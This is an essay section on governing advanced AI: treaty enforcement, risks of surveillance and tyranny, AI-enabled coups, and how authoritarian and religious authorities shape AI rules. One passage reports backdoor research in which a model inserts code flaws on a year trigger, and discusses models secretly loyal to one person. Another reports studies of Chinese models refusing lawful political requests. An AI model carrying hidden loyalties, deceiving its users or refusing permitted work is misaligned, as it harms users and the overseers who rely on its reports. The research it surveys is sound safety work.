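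Amodei has since called for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

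The essay brings the democratic-lead strategy closer to a treaty. If only the leading companies slow down, they use up their lead. If they advance at half speed while their rivals continue at the leaders' former speed, a six-month lead, roughly what Lohn estimated for the United States over China, disappears in a year. If Trump is right that the American lead is at least a year, it would last at least two. Restricting chips could make the lead last longer by slowing the rivals as well, but a slowdown of several years would probably need China's agreement and the verification that supporters of a lead had hoped to do without.

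## Would stopping every violator put too much power in too few hands?

An authority that could find and shut down every hidden AI project could use the same tools to spy on its critics and cripple its rivals. Those tools would be records of who owns each chip, inspectors inside every data centre, and switches that stop the machines. Weaker tools are harder to abuse, but they also stop fewer violators.

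### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than care.

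His main example is an imaginary history of nuclear weapons. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Suppose physicists had found in the 1930s that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass, and a few people would have destroyed cities.

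Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the worst crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People and governments also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

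The remedy depends on who would do the damage. Bostrom mentions a race to superintelligence as a case in which a few powerful actors have dangerous incentives. Watching citizens more closely does little to prevent such a race, since the government doing the watching may be taking part in it. Preventing the race calls for an authority that can restrain states.

If a technology let any individual kill millions, police would have to stop people before they acted, because the threat of punishment would not deter everyone. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. Every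 country would have to take part. Bostrom compares a state that refused on constitutional privacy grounds, even one otherwise well governed, to a failed state that harbours terrorists.

Even a very accurate system of this kind would accuse many innocent people. If one in a million of the world's 8 billion people were plotting mass murder, there would be 8,000 plotters. A system that flagged 99 percent of the plotters and only 0.1 percent of everyone else would accuse about 8 million innocent people, or roughly a thousand for each plotter. Bostrom expects that the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people per plotter after the loss of a few great cities.

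He does not recommend building any of this, and he lists the dangers. Despots could use the surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life. If a harmful ideology or special interest took over a world government, political progress might end, because no other country would be left to show a better way. Building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off would still create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". But if a government waited until the danger was clear, it might have only hours or days to build a system that takes years.

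Bostrom suggests "structured transparency" as a compromise. The system would work only if several independent bodies consented, and each official would see only the information needed for a legitimate decision. He thinks such a system may be technically possible but does not say how likely anyone is to achieve it. He would start with narrower measures, such as tracking dangerous laboratory materials and improving whistleblower programmes.

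### Objections to the remedy

The economist Bryan Caplan had already argued against world government in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited. Caplan thought that totalitarian regimes had been unstable partly because their people and leaders could see freer and richer countries elsewhere. He estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate dropped to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not decrease, and rose to 25 percent if only one country remained. Caplan admitted that he was guessing, but by his estimates the risk is 250 times higher in the second case than in the first.

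Robin Hanson, also an economist, adds in *World Government Risks Collective Suicide* that a single government can make a fatal mistake on behalf of everyone, whereas competing states can survive one another's mistakes. This argument is good for most policies but fails for a true black ball, where one state's mistake kills the others too and keeping many independent states only gives humanity more chances to make it.

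Another objection is that researchers can often tell where a line of work is heading, so governments can discourage dangerous work before it succeeds. Bostrom largely accepts this and wants societies to slow dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. But he doubts that timing alone can deal with a danger if no good defence against it is ever developed.

An AI treaty's drafters already know which technology worries them and which machines it needs, so they do not need a world government with general powers. Bostrom's dilemma therefore applies to AI in a milder form as long as dangerous AI requires large numbers of specialized chips.

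### How enforcers could abuse an AI treaty

The countries that found a treaty can exempt themselves from its rules. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would have kept its own bombs until the system was working, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement in which countries could not import advanced chips unless an international agency had certified their AI regulation, while the United States and its allies could carry out frontier training in a joint project. Countries outside that project would have to trust its owners not to use the resulting AI against them.

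MIRI's draft gives the United States and China the most control, though the limit on training binds them too. Scher and colleagues want changes to the agreement to require only a few parties, so that the coalition can respond quickly. They also suggest that the halt might end with a globally monitored project to develop AI. Whoever controlled that project would control the only legal route to superintelligence, after the coalition had spent years suppressing all the others. If they used it to seize power, they would be the violator, and nobody else would have the means to stop them.

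Inspectors can also spy on the countries they inspect. After the Gulf War, the UN commission UNSCOM searched Iraq for forbidden weapons. In early 1999, American newspapers reported, citing US officials, that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's military. The inspectors had left before American and British airstrikes in December 1998. The UN replaced the commission a year later, but Iraq did not admit inspectors again until 2002. MIRI's draft would at first require inspectors to have continuing physical access to AI chips. A company or government that feared espionage could cite Iraq as a reason to keep them out.

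Gathering chips in a few guarded buildings makes them easier to inspect but also easier to seize, because a president who wanted to take over a country's AI companies would already know where all the chips were. The kill switches in Plan A create a similar danger between countries. One critic of the AI Futures Project points out that a government might use them for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain from destroying both countries' chips.

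Emergency powers can outlast the emergency. Egypt declared a state of emergency after soldiers assassinated President Anwar Sadat in October 1981, and it lasted until May 2012. Parliament kept renewing it, and governments used it to detain opponents without trial. MIRI's proposed halt could last for decades, and the officials who judge the danger might lose their powers if they declared it over. A fixed expiry date would limit this abuse, but a violator could wait until the powers expired.

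### Why MIRI's researchers accept the risk

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk". A government could misuse centralised AI infrastructure or the systems used to monitor training runs and track researchers. They point out that the United States already inspects nuclear sites, restricts publication of some nuclear research and carries out extensive surveillance. To limit abuse, they propose multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency.

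They mainly argue that the present course is worse. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology ever made, with little public oversight and few ways to remove them. A halt would give other institutions time to prepare.

This comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence would otherwise arrive fairly soon and obey somebody. MIRI's researchers doubt that it would obey anybody, so most of their case for a halt is about the risk of extinction rather than tyranny. Someone who thinks superintelligence is 50 years away would be accepting the enforcer's powers now to prevent a distant dictatorship.

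The acceptable risk of abuse also depends on how long enforcement lasts. Suppose, with invented figures, that the world faces a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe each year. Suppose also that strict enforcement lowers this to 0.1 percent but adds a yearly chance that the enforcers establish a permanent tyranny. The table shows the results after 50 years.

| Situation | Catastrophe within 50 years | Permanent tyranny within 50 years |
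|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 39.5% | Not counted |
| Enforcement; 0.5% yearly chance of tyranny | 4.3% | 21.7% |
| Enforcement; 2% yearly chance of tyranny | 3.1% | 62.3% |

With a 0.5 percent yearly chance of tyranny, enforcement is worthwhile even if tyranny is as bad as the catastrophe. With a 2 percent yearly chance, it is worthwhile only if tyranny is less than about 58 percent as bad. The table makes the world without enforcement look better than it is, because it leaves out the chance that an unregulated company or government becomes the tyrant, the possibility MIRI's researchers stress.

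### Using AI to seize power

Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials who obey them. Bostrom mentions that the leaders of the August 1991 coup in Moscow held all three of the briefcases that controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. The coup still collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could replace the people whose cooperation a coup requires.

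A head of state might, for example, order an army to adopt AI systems that are loyal to him personally and will carry out orders human soldiers would refuse. An executive at an AI company could act more quietly, training a model that appears to serve its users but secretly serves one person. If that model helped to build its successors, it could build the same loyalty into them, and years later many government offices and weapons might depend on them. A small group might also gain exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design, perhaps before the public learns it exists.

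Hidden behaviour of this kind is technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But auditors can sometimes find hidden aims. When Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a concealed objective into a model and asked four teams to look for it, three found it. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data, which suggests that outside auditors need much more access than an ordinary customer has.

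Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers and governments forbid AI from assisting coups, require military AI to follow the law, audit models for secret loyalties and protect them from tampering. They also recommend that several independent groups have access to the most capable systems, so that no single office has exclusive access, and that governments buy AI from more than one supplier. But company heads and political leaders, including some the rules are meant to restrain, would have to adopt many of these rules. These leaders may agree more readily now, while none of them knows who would benefit from a coup.

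A slowdown would give legislatures and courts more time to put such safeguards in place. But a treaty that permitted only one advanced project would give that project exclusive access by law. And if every country used the same few approved models, a secret loyalty in one of them could affect all its users at once.

In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that a human coup would also make it easier for a misaligned AI to take power. The plotters would have to trust AI to win power for them, and they could not easily use other people to keep it under control. If so, safeguards against coups would also reduce the risk of losing control of AI, and the two aims would not always compete.

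### Does chip regulation affect ordinary people?

When critics called Plan A a global panopticon, Scott Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026 that its rules apply to the chip industry, not to ordinary people. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would have to register and admit inspectors. He compares this to the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which cause doctors and patients a lot of trouble but have not produced a police state. He also says the Trump administration quietly adopted several chip rules in January 2026, including checks on chip buyers' customers, without provoking similar complaints.

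The number of places affected supports him, at least for large sites. A regime limited to data centres above 10 megawatts would cover at most about 1,300 sites worldwide, fewer than the number of restaurants inspected in many countries. MIRI's draft would also cover much smaller sites. Its threshold is 16 H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, an amount a university department or a medium-sized company could afford.

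But a rule that applies only to data centres can still affect everyone who uses them. The critic of the AI Futures Project argues that Plan A's monitoring would give governments physical access to readable copies of what passes through AI systems, at a time when people use AI to run businesses and plan political campaigns. Plan A does include "zero data retention", which means the provider does not store users' conversations. But according to the critic, the plan limits firm guarantees of this to 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity and partial guarantees to 100 million, compared with 100 billion that have no guarantee. If the world used all of this capacity, about 99.9 percent of it would have no guarantee.

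The plan's defenders reply that privacy is already weak. According to Alexander, OpenAI banned a user over violent conversations months before that person killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, and about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities. One of the plan's creators wrote that it would still work with a much larger private share, and that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI. Another participant expected European governments to insist on audits because none would want the others reading its secrets.

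Alexander's case is strong for the chip rules but weaker for the rest of the plan. Washington and Beijing would each have a strong interest in checking the other's chips, but less interest in checking that the other respected its citizens' privacy, so they could agree to keep the monitoring and drop the privacy rules. A participant in the same discussion argued more generally that any plan that avoids concentrating power could be replaced by a similar plan that lets the people carrying it out keep the power, and that they would rationally prefer the second plan. One of Plan A's defenders answered that concentration comes in degrees, and that several governments, some of them democratic, would be much less dangerous than one dictator. Alexander also admits that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power and leave out the parts that spread it.

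### What if dangerous AI needs only small machines?

Alexander's reply depends on dangerous AI continuing to need expensive chips, and better algorithms are reducing that need. The table shows how long it would take for a single H100 to match what a larger cluster can do today, if the compute needed for a given capability kept falling at each rate.

| H100s needed today | Falls 3 times a year | Falls 6 times a year | Falls 16 times a year |
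|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 2.5 years |
| 10,000 | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 3.3 years |
| 100,000 | 10.5 years | 6.4 years | 4.2 years |

These times are probably too short, because small machines gain less from many of the improvements and may lack the memory for a large model however long they run. The times still show why a treaty that begins with a few hundred data centres might have to expand within a decade. If it kept expanding, enforcement would eventually mean monitoring home computers, which would turn the milder form of Bostrom's dilemma into the full one.

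The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research partly because they do not know whether monitoring consumer computers is feasible and consider it morally undesirable anyway. If the restrictions worked, regulators could leave home computers alone, which would protect most people's privacy. But inspectors would have to watch researchers, and governments would have to prohibit some scientific publications, severely limiting researchers' freedom.

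Plan A treats consumer devices differently. If their production were heading towards about twice today's level, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, governments might cap sales or require chips that cannot train AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, nobody would need a licence for a laptop, though some buyers might pay a tax. These limits would prevent someone from combining huge numbers of devices, but they would not help if one ordinary computer that someone already owns were enough to build an unconstrained AI.

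The problem becomes worse once somebody has trained a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues warn that governments would then have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which would require more invasive measures. Before such a model exists, governments can focus on large data centres, whereas later they might have to search for copies. This complicates the usual view that strict limits should wait until the danger is certain.

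### Spreading AI widely instead

Some people would rather prevent domination by giving many people powerful AI. When Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI in December 2015, Musk said the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group had a monopoly. A few months later, Bostrom objected that nobody would want to give everyone a button that could do bad things to the world.

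Both arguments are right about some dangers. If one company tries to use its AI to manipulate an election or take over an industry, rivals with equally good AI can expose it or compete with it. But they may be unable to undo the release of a pathogen. Wide distribution of powerful AI therefore works best where others can resist the harm, and worst for weakest-link problems, where one actor is enough to cause it.

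It also increases the number of possible violators, which makes the unilateralist's curse worse. If each developer has an independent 1 percent chance of a wrongful launch each year, the yearly chance of at least one is 2 percent with two developers and 14 percent with 15. With 10,000 capable groups, at least one wrongful launch within the year would be almost certain even if each group's chance were only 0.1 percent.

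Plan A is meant to fall between these extremes. It would ban new open-weight models after 2030 but require companies to publish their research, so that any company with enough compute could build a comparable AI. Astral Codex Ten describes the intended result as 10 to 15 companies in three to five countries, all with about equally good AI. The number of countries probably matters more than the number of companies, because a president who can command one company can usually command its domestic competitors too.

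The ban on open-weight models is the most disputed part of this compromise. The critic of the AI Futures Project values these models because a company can run them on its own servers, where a provider can't monitor them. He compares them to strong encryption, which protects even people who seldom use it, because they can switch to it if a government turns against them. A defender of the ban replied that without it he would expect terrorists to engineer pandemics. One of Plan A's creators agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but thought better defences built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes.

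Publishing a model's weights also spreads power less evenly than it seems to. A citizen with one copy and a government with a million copies have the same model, but the government can run a million tasks at once. Open weights can still protect a dissident's conversations or help a newspaper analyse a leaked archive. But to counterbalance a government or a large company, other groups would also need a substantial share of the chips, and inspectors would have to watch each of those groups too.

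## Would authoritarian or religious leaders write the rules to suit themselves?

Governments would write any treaty on AI, and many of the people who run them never face a free election. A ruler who signs a rule against "dangerous" AI may be less worried about superintelligence than about a chatbot that helps people organise a strike. Political scientists have studied what such rulers want from laws and treaties, and the AI rules of China, the Vatican and other authorities provide some evidence of whether their conclusions are right.

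### What a leader with few supporters wants

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in a 2003 book, assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) explains its main terms. The selectorate, S, is everyone with a real say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. In a democracy W may be close to half the voters, while in a military dictatorship it may be a few hundred officers.

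Leaders can reward their coalition with private goods, such as money and contracts, or with public goods that benefit everybody. A leader with $1 billion to spend can give each member of a 1,000-person coalition $1 million. If the coalition is 20 million people, each would get only $50, so the leader does better to build hospitals. Supporters in a small coalition also have good reason to stay loyal. If they help a challenger take over, each has only a W/S chance (coalition size divided by selectorate size) of a lasting place in the new coalition. That chance is 0.1 percent if the leader needs 1,000 people out of a selectorate of a million.

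Free speech, a free press and freedom of assembly are public goods that make the economy more productive, but they also help citizens judge the government and organise against it. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, a revolt is therefore more likely to succeed where people have more of these freedoms. A leader who fears a revolt can either suppress these freedoms or try to satisfy the public with more public goods. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that governments with income from oil or foreign aid tended to choose suppression, since they depend less on their citizens' work. An AI that replaced most workers might have the same effect as oil.

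The statistics behind the theory are weaker than its logic. Its measure of coalition size is based partly on a common index of democracy, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2006) showed that the method used to separate them credited coalition size with effects it shared with democracy. When Clarke and Stone controlled for democracy properly, most of the important findings disappeared, and larger coalitions went with lower government spending instead of higher. This matters less for AI rules, because a dictator has reason to fear free speech whether the cause is his small coalition or the lack of elections.

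On this theory, a dictator would want rules that stop AI from helping his opponents organise but let his own police use it freely. He would also want to prevent an AI that nobody controls, because it would remove him along with everyone else. Nor would he want a general or a company to have a superintelligence. He could therefore sincerely support a limit on the most powerful systems for selfish reasons.

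### Treaties that help rulers stay in power

Ginsburg (2020), in *Authoritarian International Law?*, applies similar reasoning to treaties. He defines authoritarian international law as rules and practices designed to help authoritarian governments survive and extend their reach. Much of the law that such governments accept does not fit this definition. An agreement to manage a shared river, for instance, serves any sort of government, so a treaty is not authoritarian just because dictators sign it.

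Ginsburg expects authoritarian governments to prefer negotiation to international courts. Losing a case embarrasses an elected government, but it could help a dictator's opponents mobilise against him. That preference would be a problem for an AI treaty, which needs outsiders to judge whether a government has cheated.

His main example is the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which China and Russia founded with several Central Asian states. Its members agreed in 2001 to fight the "three evils" of terrorism, separatism and extremism. Their definition of terrorism mostly follows older treaties, but the other two definitions were new to international law. The definition of extremism at first covered violent acts, and later agreements extended it to "ideology and practice".

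These definitions make it easier to extradite dissidents. Many extradition treaties let a government refuse to hand over someone wanted for a political offence, but not if a multilateral treaty requires both countries to prosecute or extradite for that crime. The members made separatism and extremism treaty crimes, so fewer people have this protection. After riots in the Chinese city of Urumqi in 2009, Kyrgyzstan detained the organisers of an anti-China protest, and Kazakhstan and Russia sent back suspects and dissidents who had fled.

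A vaguely worded AI treaty could let governments enforce their censorship abroad. Under MIRI's draft treaty, researchers who continue banned work abroad risk arrest. If governments stretched the definition of banned work to include building models that discuss forbidden subjects, they could pursue a programmer abroad who had only removed a model's censorship.

Hurd (2020) replies to Ginsburg that democratic and authoritarian governments both use law for their own ends, though those ends may differ. Ginsburg himself observes that powerful states dislike legal constraints whatever their form of government, and that after the Cold War the United States chose which obligations to follow.

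### Why governments that torture joined the treaty against torture

A dictator may also sign a treaty without intending to keep it. The UN Convention against Torture, in force since 1987, obliges governments to outlaw torture and report on how they prevent it. Vreeland (2008), in *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, found that dictatorships that used torture were more likely to join than those that did not. On one of his two measures of torture, dictatorships that did not practise it never ratified the convention between 1985 and 1996. Those with occasional torture ratified at a rate of 3.4 percent a year, and those with frequent torture at 5.8 percent.

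Vreeland thinks legal opposition parties make dictatorships more likely both to torture and to sign the convention. In a closed dictatorship, fear stops nearly everyone from opposing the regime, so its police torture fewer people. Where a dictator tolerates several parties, more people test how much opposition he will allow, and the police torture more of them. But the parties can also press for concessions, and joining the convention is an easy one to grant. Vreeland counts multiple parties in 29 of the 46 dictatorships that signed (63 percent), although such regimes made up only 43 percent of his observations. Augusto Pinochet, for example, legalised parties in Chile in 1987, signed the convention the same year and ratified it the next.

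*Why do authoritarian regimes sign the convention against torture?* suggests that a ruler signs the convention and then openly breaks it to show his opponents what he is willing to do to stay in power.

Joining carried little risk, partly because the convention's committee can investigate complaints from individuals or other governments only if the accused country has separately agreed to let it. Far fewer dictatorships agreed to this than signed the convention. The number of signatures on an AI treaty would likewise be weak evidence of who meant to obey it. A government's willingness to admit inspectors would be better evidence.

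### China's tests for AI models

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They require respect for "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power, harms the national image or undermines social stability. They also prohibit terrorist propaganda and pornography, and require providers to prevent discrimination and respect privacy.

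Officials and companies then developed tests for these demands. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, lists 31 risks in five groups. Its reference methods specify how many keywords and test questions providers need for each.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum keywords for each | Minimum test questions for each |
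|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates core socialist values | 8 | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as copying protected works | 5 | No minimum | 20 |
| Violations of people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | No minimum | 20 |
| Wrong or useless answers in services such as medicine | 2 | No minimum | 20 |

At least 90 percent of sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. Providers also need at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and at least 500 that it must answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and heroes, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse everything political and must instead get it to give acceptable answers.

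Three of the eight risks in the first group are mainly risks to the state: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism or social instability. Many democracies also restrict terrorist propaganda, incitement to ethnic hatred and some pornography. "False and harmful information" could mean a made-up cure for cancer or an accurate report that an official denies.

Much of the rest of the standard protects ordinary people. For instance, users must be able to stop a company from training on what they type, and if the company offers this as a menu option, it must take no more than four clicks. DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud company and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security were among the organisations that helped draft the standard. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, considers it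 unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter measures in such a competitive industry.

### What Chinese models refuse to do

In a study published in 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 political questions. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36 percent and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3 percent. A high refusal rate does not prove political control, because a generally cautious model also refuses a lot.

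In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to tell the two apart. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity on 18 topics. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, for a total of 216 prompts. Only the city names and the word for the government changed between versions. Half of the requests involved organising other people, and the rest only expressed an opinion. Half supported the government and half opposed it.

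The Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about another place. They were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people, even for a peaceful rally in support of the government. Organising affected refusals more than criticism did. Earlier research found that human censors on Chinese social media likewise often left harsh criticism online but removed posts that might bring people together. This fits Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's argument that rulers fear the freedoms that help citizens coordinate.

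The models were also cruder than the human censors. They refused some criticism that involved no organising, although they could distinguish criticism from organising when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests. A company may refuse too much because officials can punish it for a forbidden answer but rarely for an unnecessary refusal. The strictest models were also not the hardest to bypass by rewording a request.

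Liu and colleagues cannot say whether regulation caused these patterns, because Chinese models also differ in training data and design. Their comparison of overall refusal rates is weaker evidence than the experiment, because it covers only four Chinese and four American models and the result depends on which models are included.

Like Chinese models, some Russian and American models treat domestic subjects differently. According to *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked about Russian politicians. Google's Gemini, used through its own website with safety filters on, refused most often when asked about politicians from the United States and other developed countries. Some refusals in that study only meant that the model did not recognise the name.

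The experiment with place names suggests a simple test for other rules. A rule that protects people in general should apply equally when someone replaces the ruler's name with a rival's. A ban on helping people make nerve gas passes this test, but a ban on harming one state's image fails it.

### What China asks for abroad

The Indian Express column *AI global governance needs China to sign on* contrasts China's strict control of AI at home with its diplomacy, which presents AI as a right of developing countries and favours the UN. China has also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. The column warns that a regime without China would become a Western club and might lead to a rival Chinese standards bloc.

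China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 suggests the wording China might seek in a treaty. It opposes the use of AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' internal affairs and social order. Any government might want protection from foreign propaganda made with AI. But a government could also use the same wording to object to a foreign chatbot that tells citizens about a massacre the government denies.

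### The UN Cybercrime Convention

The UN Convention against Cybercrime is an example of a global rule about computers that authoritarian governments proposed and others negotiated over. Russia never joined the main earlier treaty, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, and wanted an alternative. In November 2019 the UN General Assembly backed a Russian-supported resolution on cybercrime by 88 votes to 58, with 34 abstentions. Ginsburg reports that supporters included China, Iran, Syria and Venezuela. A European official told reporters that the plan was really about "who controls the internet".

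Russia's 2021 draft of the UN cybercrime convention would have created offences related to extremism and to inciting subversive activities, but negotiators removed them. The final text, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote in December 2024, requires countries to outlaw acts including hacking, computer fraud, child sexual abuse material and the sharing of intimate images without consent. It also rules out any interpretation that would permit the suppression of human rights, including free expression. Iran tried to delete that clause near the end of the talks and lost by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions.

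The critics' main worry is cooperation between police forces. Under the convention, countries must help each other collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Saudi Arabia's 2007 cybercrime law allows up to five years in prison for producing online material that offends religious values or public morals. If Saudi Arabia and another country both ratified the convention, the Saudi police could use it to ask the other country for data about someone accused of mocking religion.

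The other country could refuse if the act is not a crime there, or if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request was made to punish someone for their religion or political opinions. But it does not have to, and a government that shares the Saudi view could hand over the data. The accused might never find out. Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, also object that the limits on surveillance depend heavily on each country's law, so they are weakest where people need them most. Technology companies warned that governments could prosecute researchers who look for security flaws in good faith.

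Supporters of the UN cybercrime convention had reasons unrelated to silencing critics. Countries outside the Council of Europe need an invitation to join the Budapest Convention, and most had no part in writing it. Many developing countries wanted quicker access to evidence held abroad, a 24-hour contact point in every country, and help with training their police. The European Union signed the UN convention when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

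Russia therefore got a treaty, but without the crimes it had wanted the treaty to cover. The negotiation suggests that authoritarian governments cannot dictate a global treaty as long as many others take part. It also suggests that general terms in an AI treaty, such as "serious crime", need scrutiny because each government can define them in its own law.

### The Vatican's rules and the popes' appeals

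Vatican City, which has fewer than a thousand inhabitants, has had its own guidelines on AI since 1 January 2025. They forbid uses that discriminate against people, harm them through subliminal manipulation or shut out people with disabilities. They let courts use AI for research but require human judges to interpret the law. They also forbid uses that conflict with the pope's mission or the integrity of the Catholic Church.

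The clauses on discrimination and manipulation protect anyone, but the clause on the pope's mission protects an institution and could in principle apply to an AI that helps a journalist investigate it. However, these rules govern the Vatican's own territory and offices, and many employers forbid staff to use office software against the organisation. The same clause would be much more troubling in a global treaty, but the Vatican has not asked for that.

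The Vatican has asked for something quite different abroad. The Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Pontifical Academy for Life launched in February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the Italian government and the UN's food agency, commits its signatories to transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Jewish and Muslim leaders joined in 2023, and representatives of several Asian religions joined in Hiroshima in 2024. None of the six principles mentions Catholic doctrine or protects clergy from criticism. However, the Rome Call has no inspectors or penalties, so a company can sign it and change little.

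Pope Francis called for a binding international treaty on AI in his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024. At the G7 summit that June, he asked governments to ban lethal autonomous weapons and said that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. His successor, Leo XIV, criticised delegating life-and-death decisions to machines in his peace message for January 2026. In another message that month, he warned about the power of the few companies behind AI and about chatbots that imitate affection.

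It is hard to see how the Church would gain power from a ban on autonomous weapons. Selectorate theory also barely applies to a pope. Leo XIV needed 89 votes from 133 cardinals to be elected in May 2025, but nobody can vote a pope out, so he doesn't need a coalition to keep his office. The Church does have an interest in being heard on moral questions. That may explain why it speaks about AI at all, but that interest does not make its proposals self-serving.

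### Iran and Saudi Arabia

Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, told the Iranian cabinet in August 2024 that the country had to master the deeper layers of AI quickly, because powerful states might later create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency and stop others from going further without permission. Iranian officials could therefore suspect that Washington would write the rules to suit itself. That suspicion has some basis, since several proposals for an AI treaty would reserve the most advanced work for a few countries.

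Iran's use of AI shows which exceptions it might want. A UN fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that the authorities used drones, facial recognition and a phone app to enforce the compulsory headscarf. A treaty that banned such surveillance would limit a tool the government uses against women who defy it. Iran could accept a treaty that covered only the size of training runs without giving up this surveillance.

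Not every religious rule in Iran is like this. Clerics in Qom, the centre of Iranian religious scholarship, have explored using AI to search texts and prepare religious rulings faster, but insist that a human scholar must issue the ruling. This protects the clerics' position, and it also protects believers from quotations invented by a chatbot. The Vatican's rule that only human judges may interpret the law has the same two effects, as does a medical association's rule that only doctors may diagnose patients.

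Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority published ethical principles for AI in 2023. The principles are voluntary for developers and cover fairness, privacy, safety, transparency and accountability. Apart from some references to cultural values, they are similar to European principles. In August 2025 the state-backed company Humain released an Arabic chatbot that it promoted as fluent in Islamic culture and values. A chatbot designed for Muslim users is no more sinister than a Catholic school, as long as people can choose a different chatbot.

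Saudi Arabia shields its rulers through its laws on terrorism and cybercrime rather than its AI principles. In 2022 a court used those laws to sentence Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student, to 34 years in prison for her posts on Twitter. Later courts cut the sentence, and she left prison in 2025. A government gives up little by accepting generous AI rules if it can already punish critics under its ordinary criminal law.

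### Elected governments and company owners

President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and a supplier that breaks these terms may have to pay for its model's removal. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology and cites an AI that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures. Google's Gemini did this in early 2024, and Google suspended the feature.

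A demand for accurate answers protects everyone who uses a government service. But the order singles out one set of ideas, which Trump had campaigned against, and names none that his supporters favour. The people who wrote it would see it very differently if it singled out their own ideas instead. It also leaves officials a lot of room to decide what counts as neutral, much as Chinese officials decide what harms social stability.

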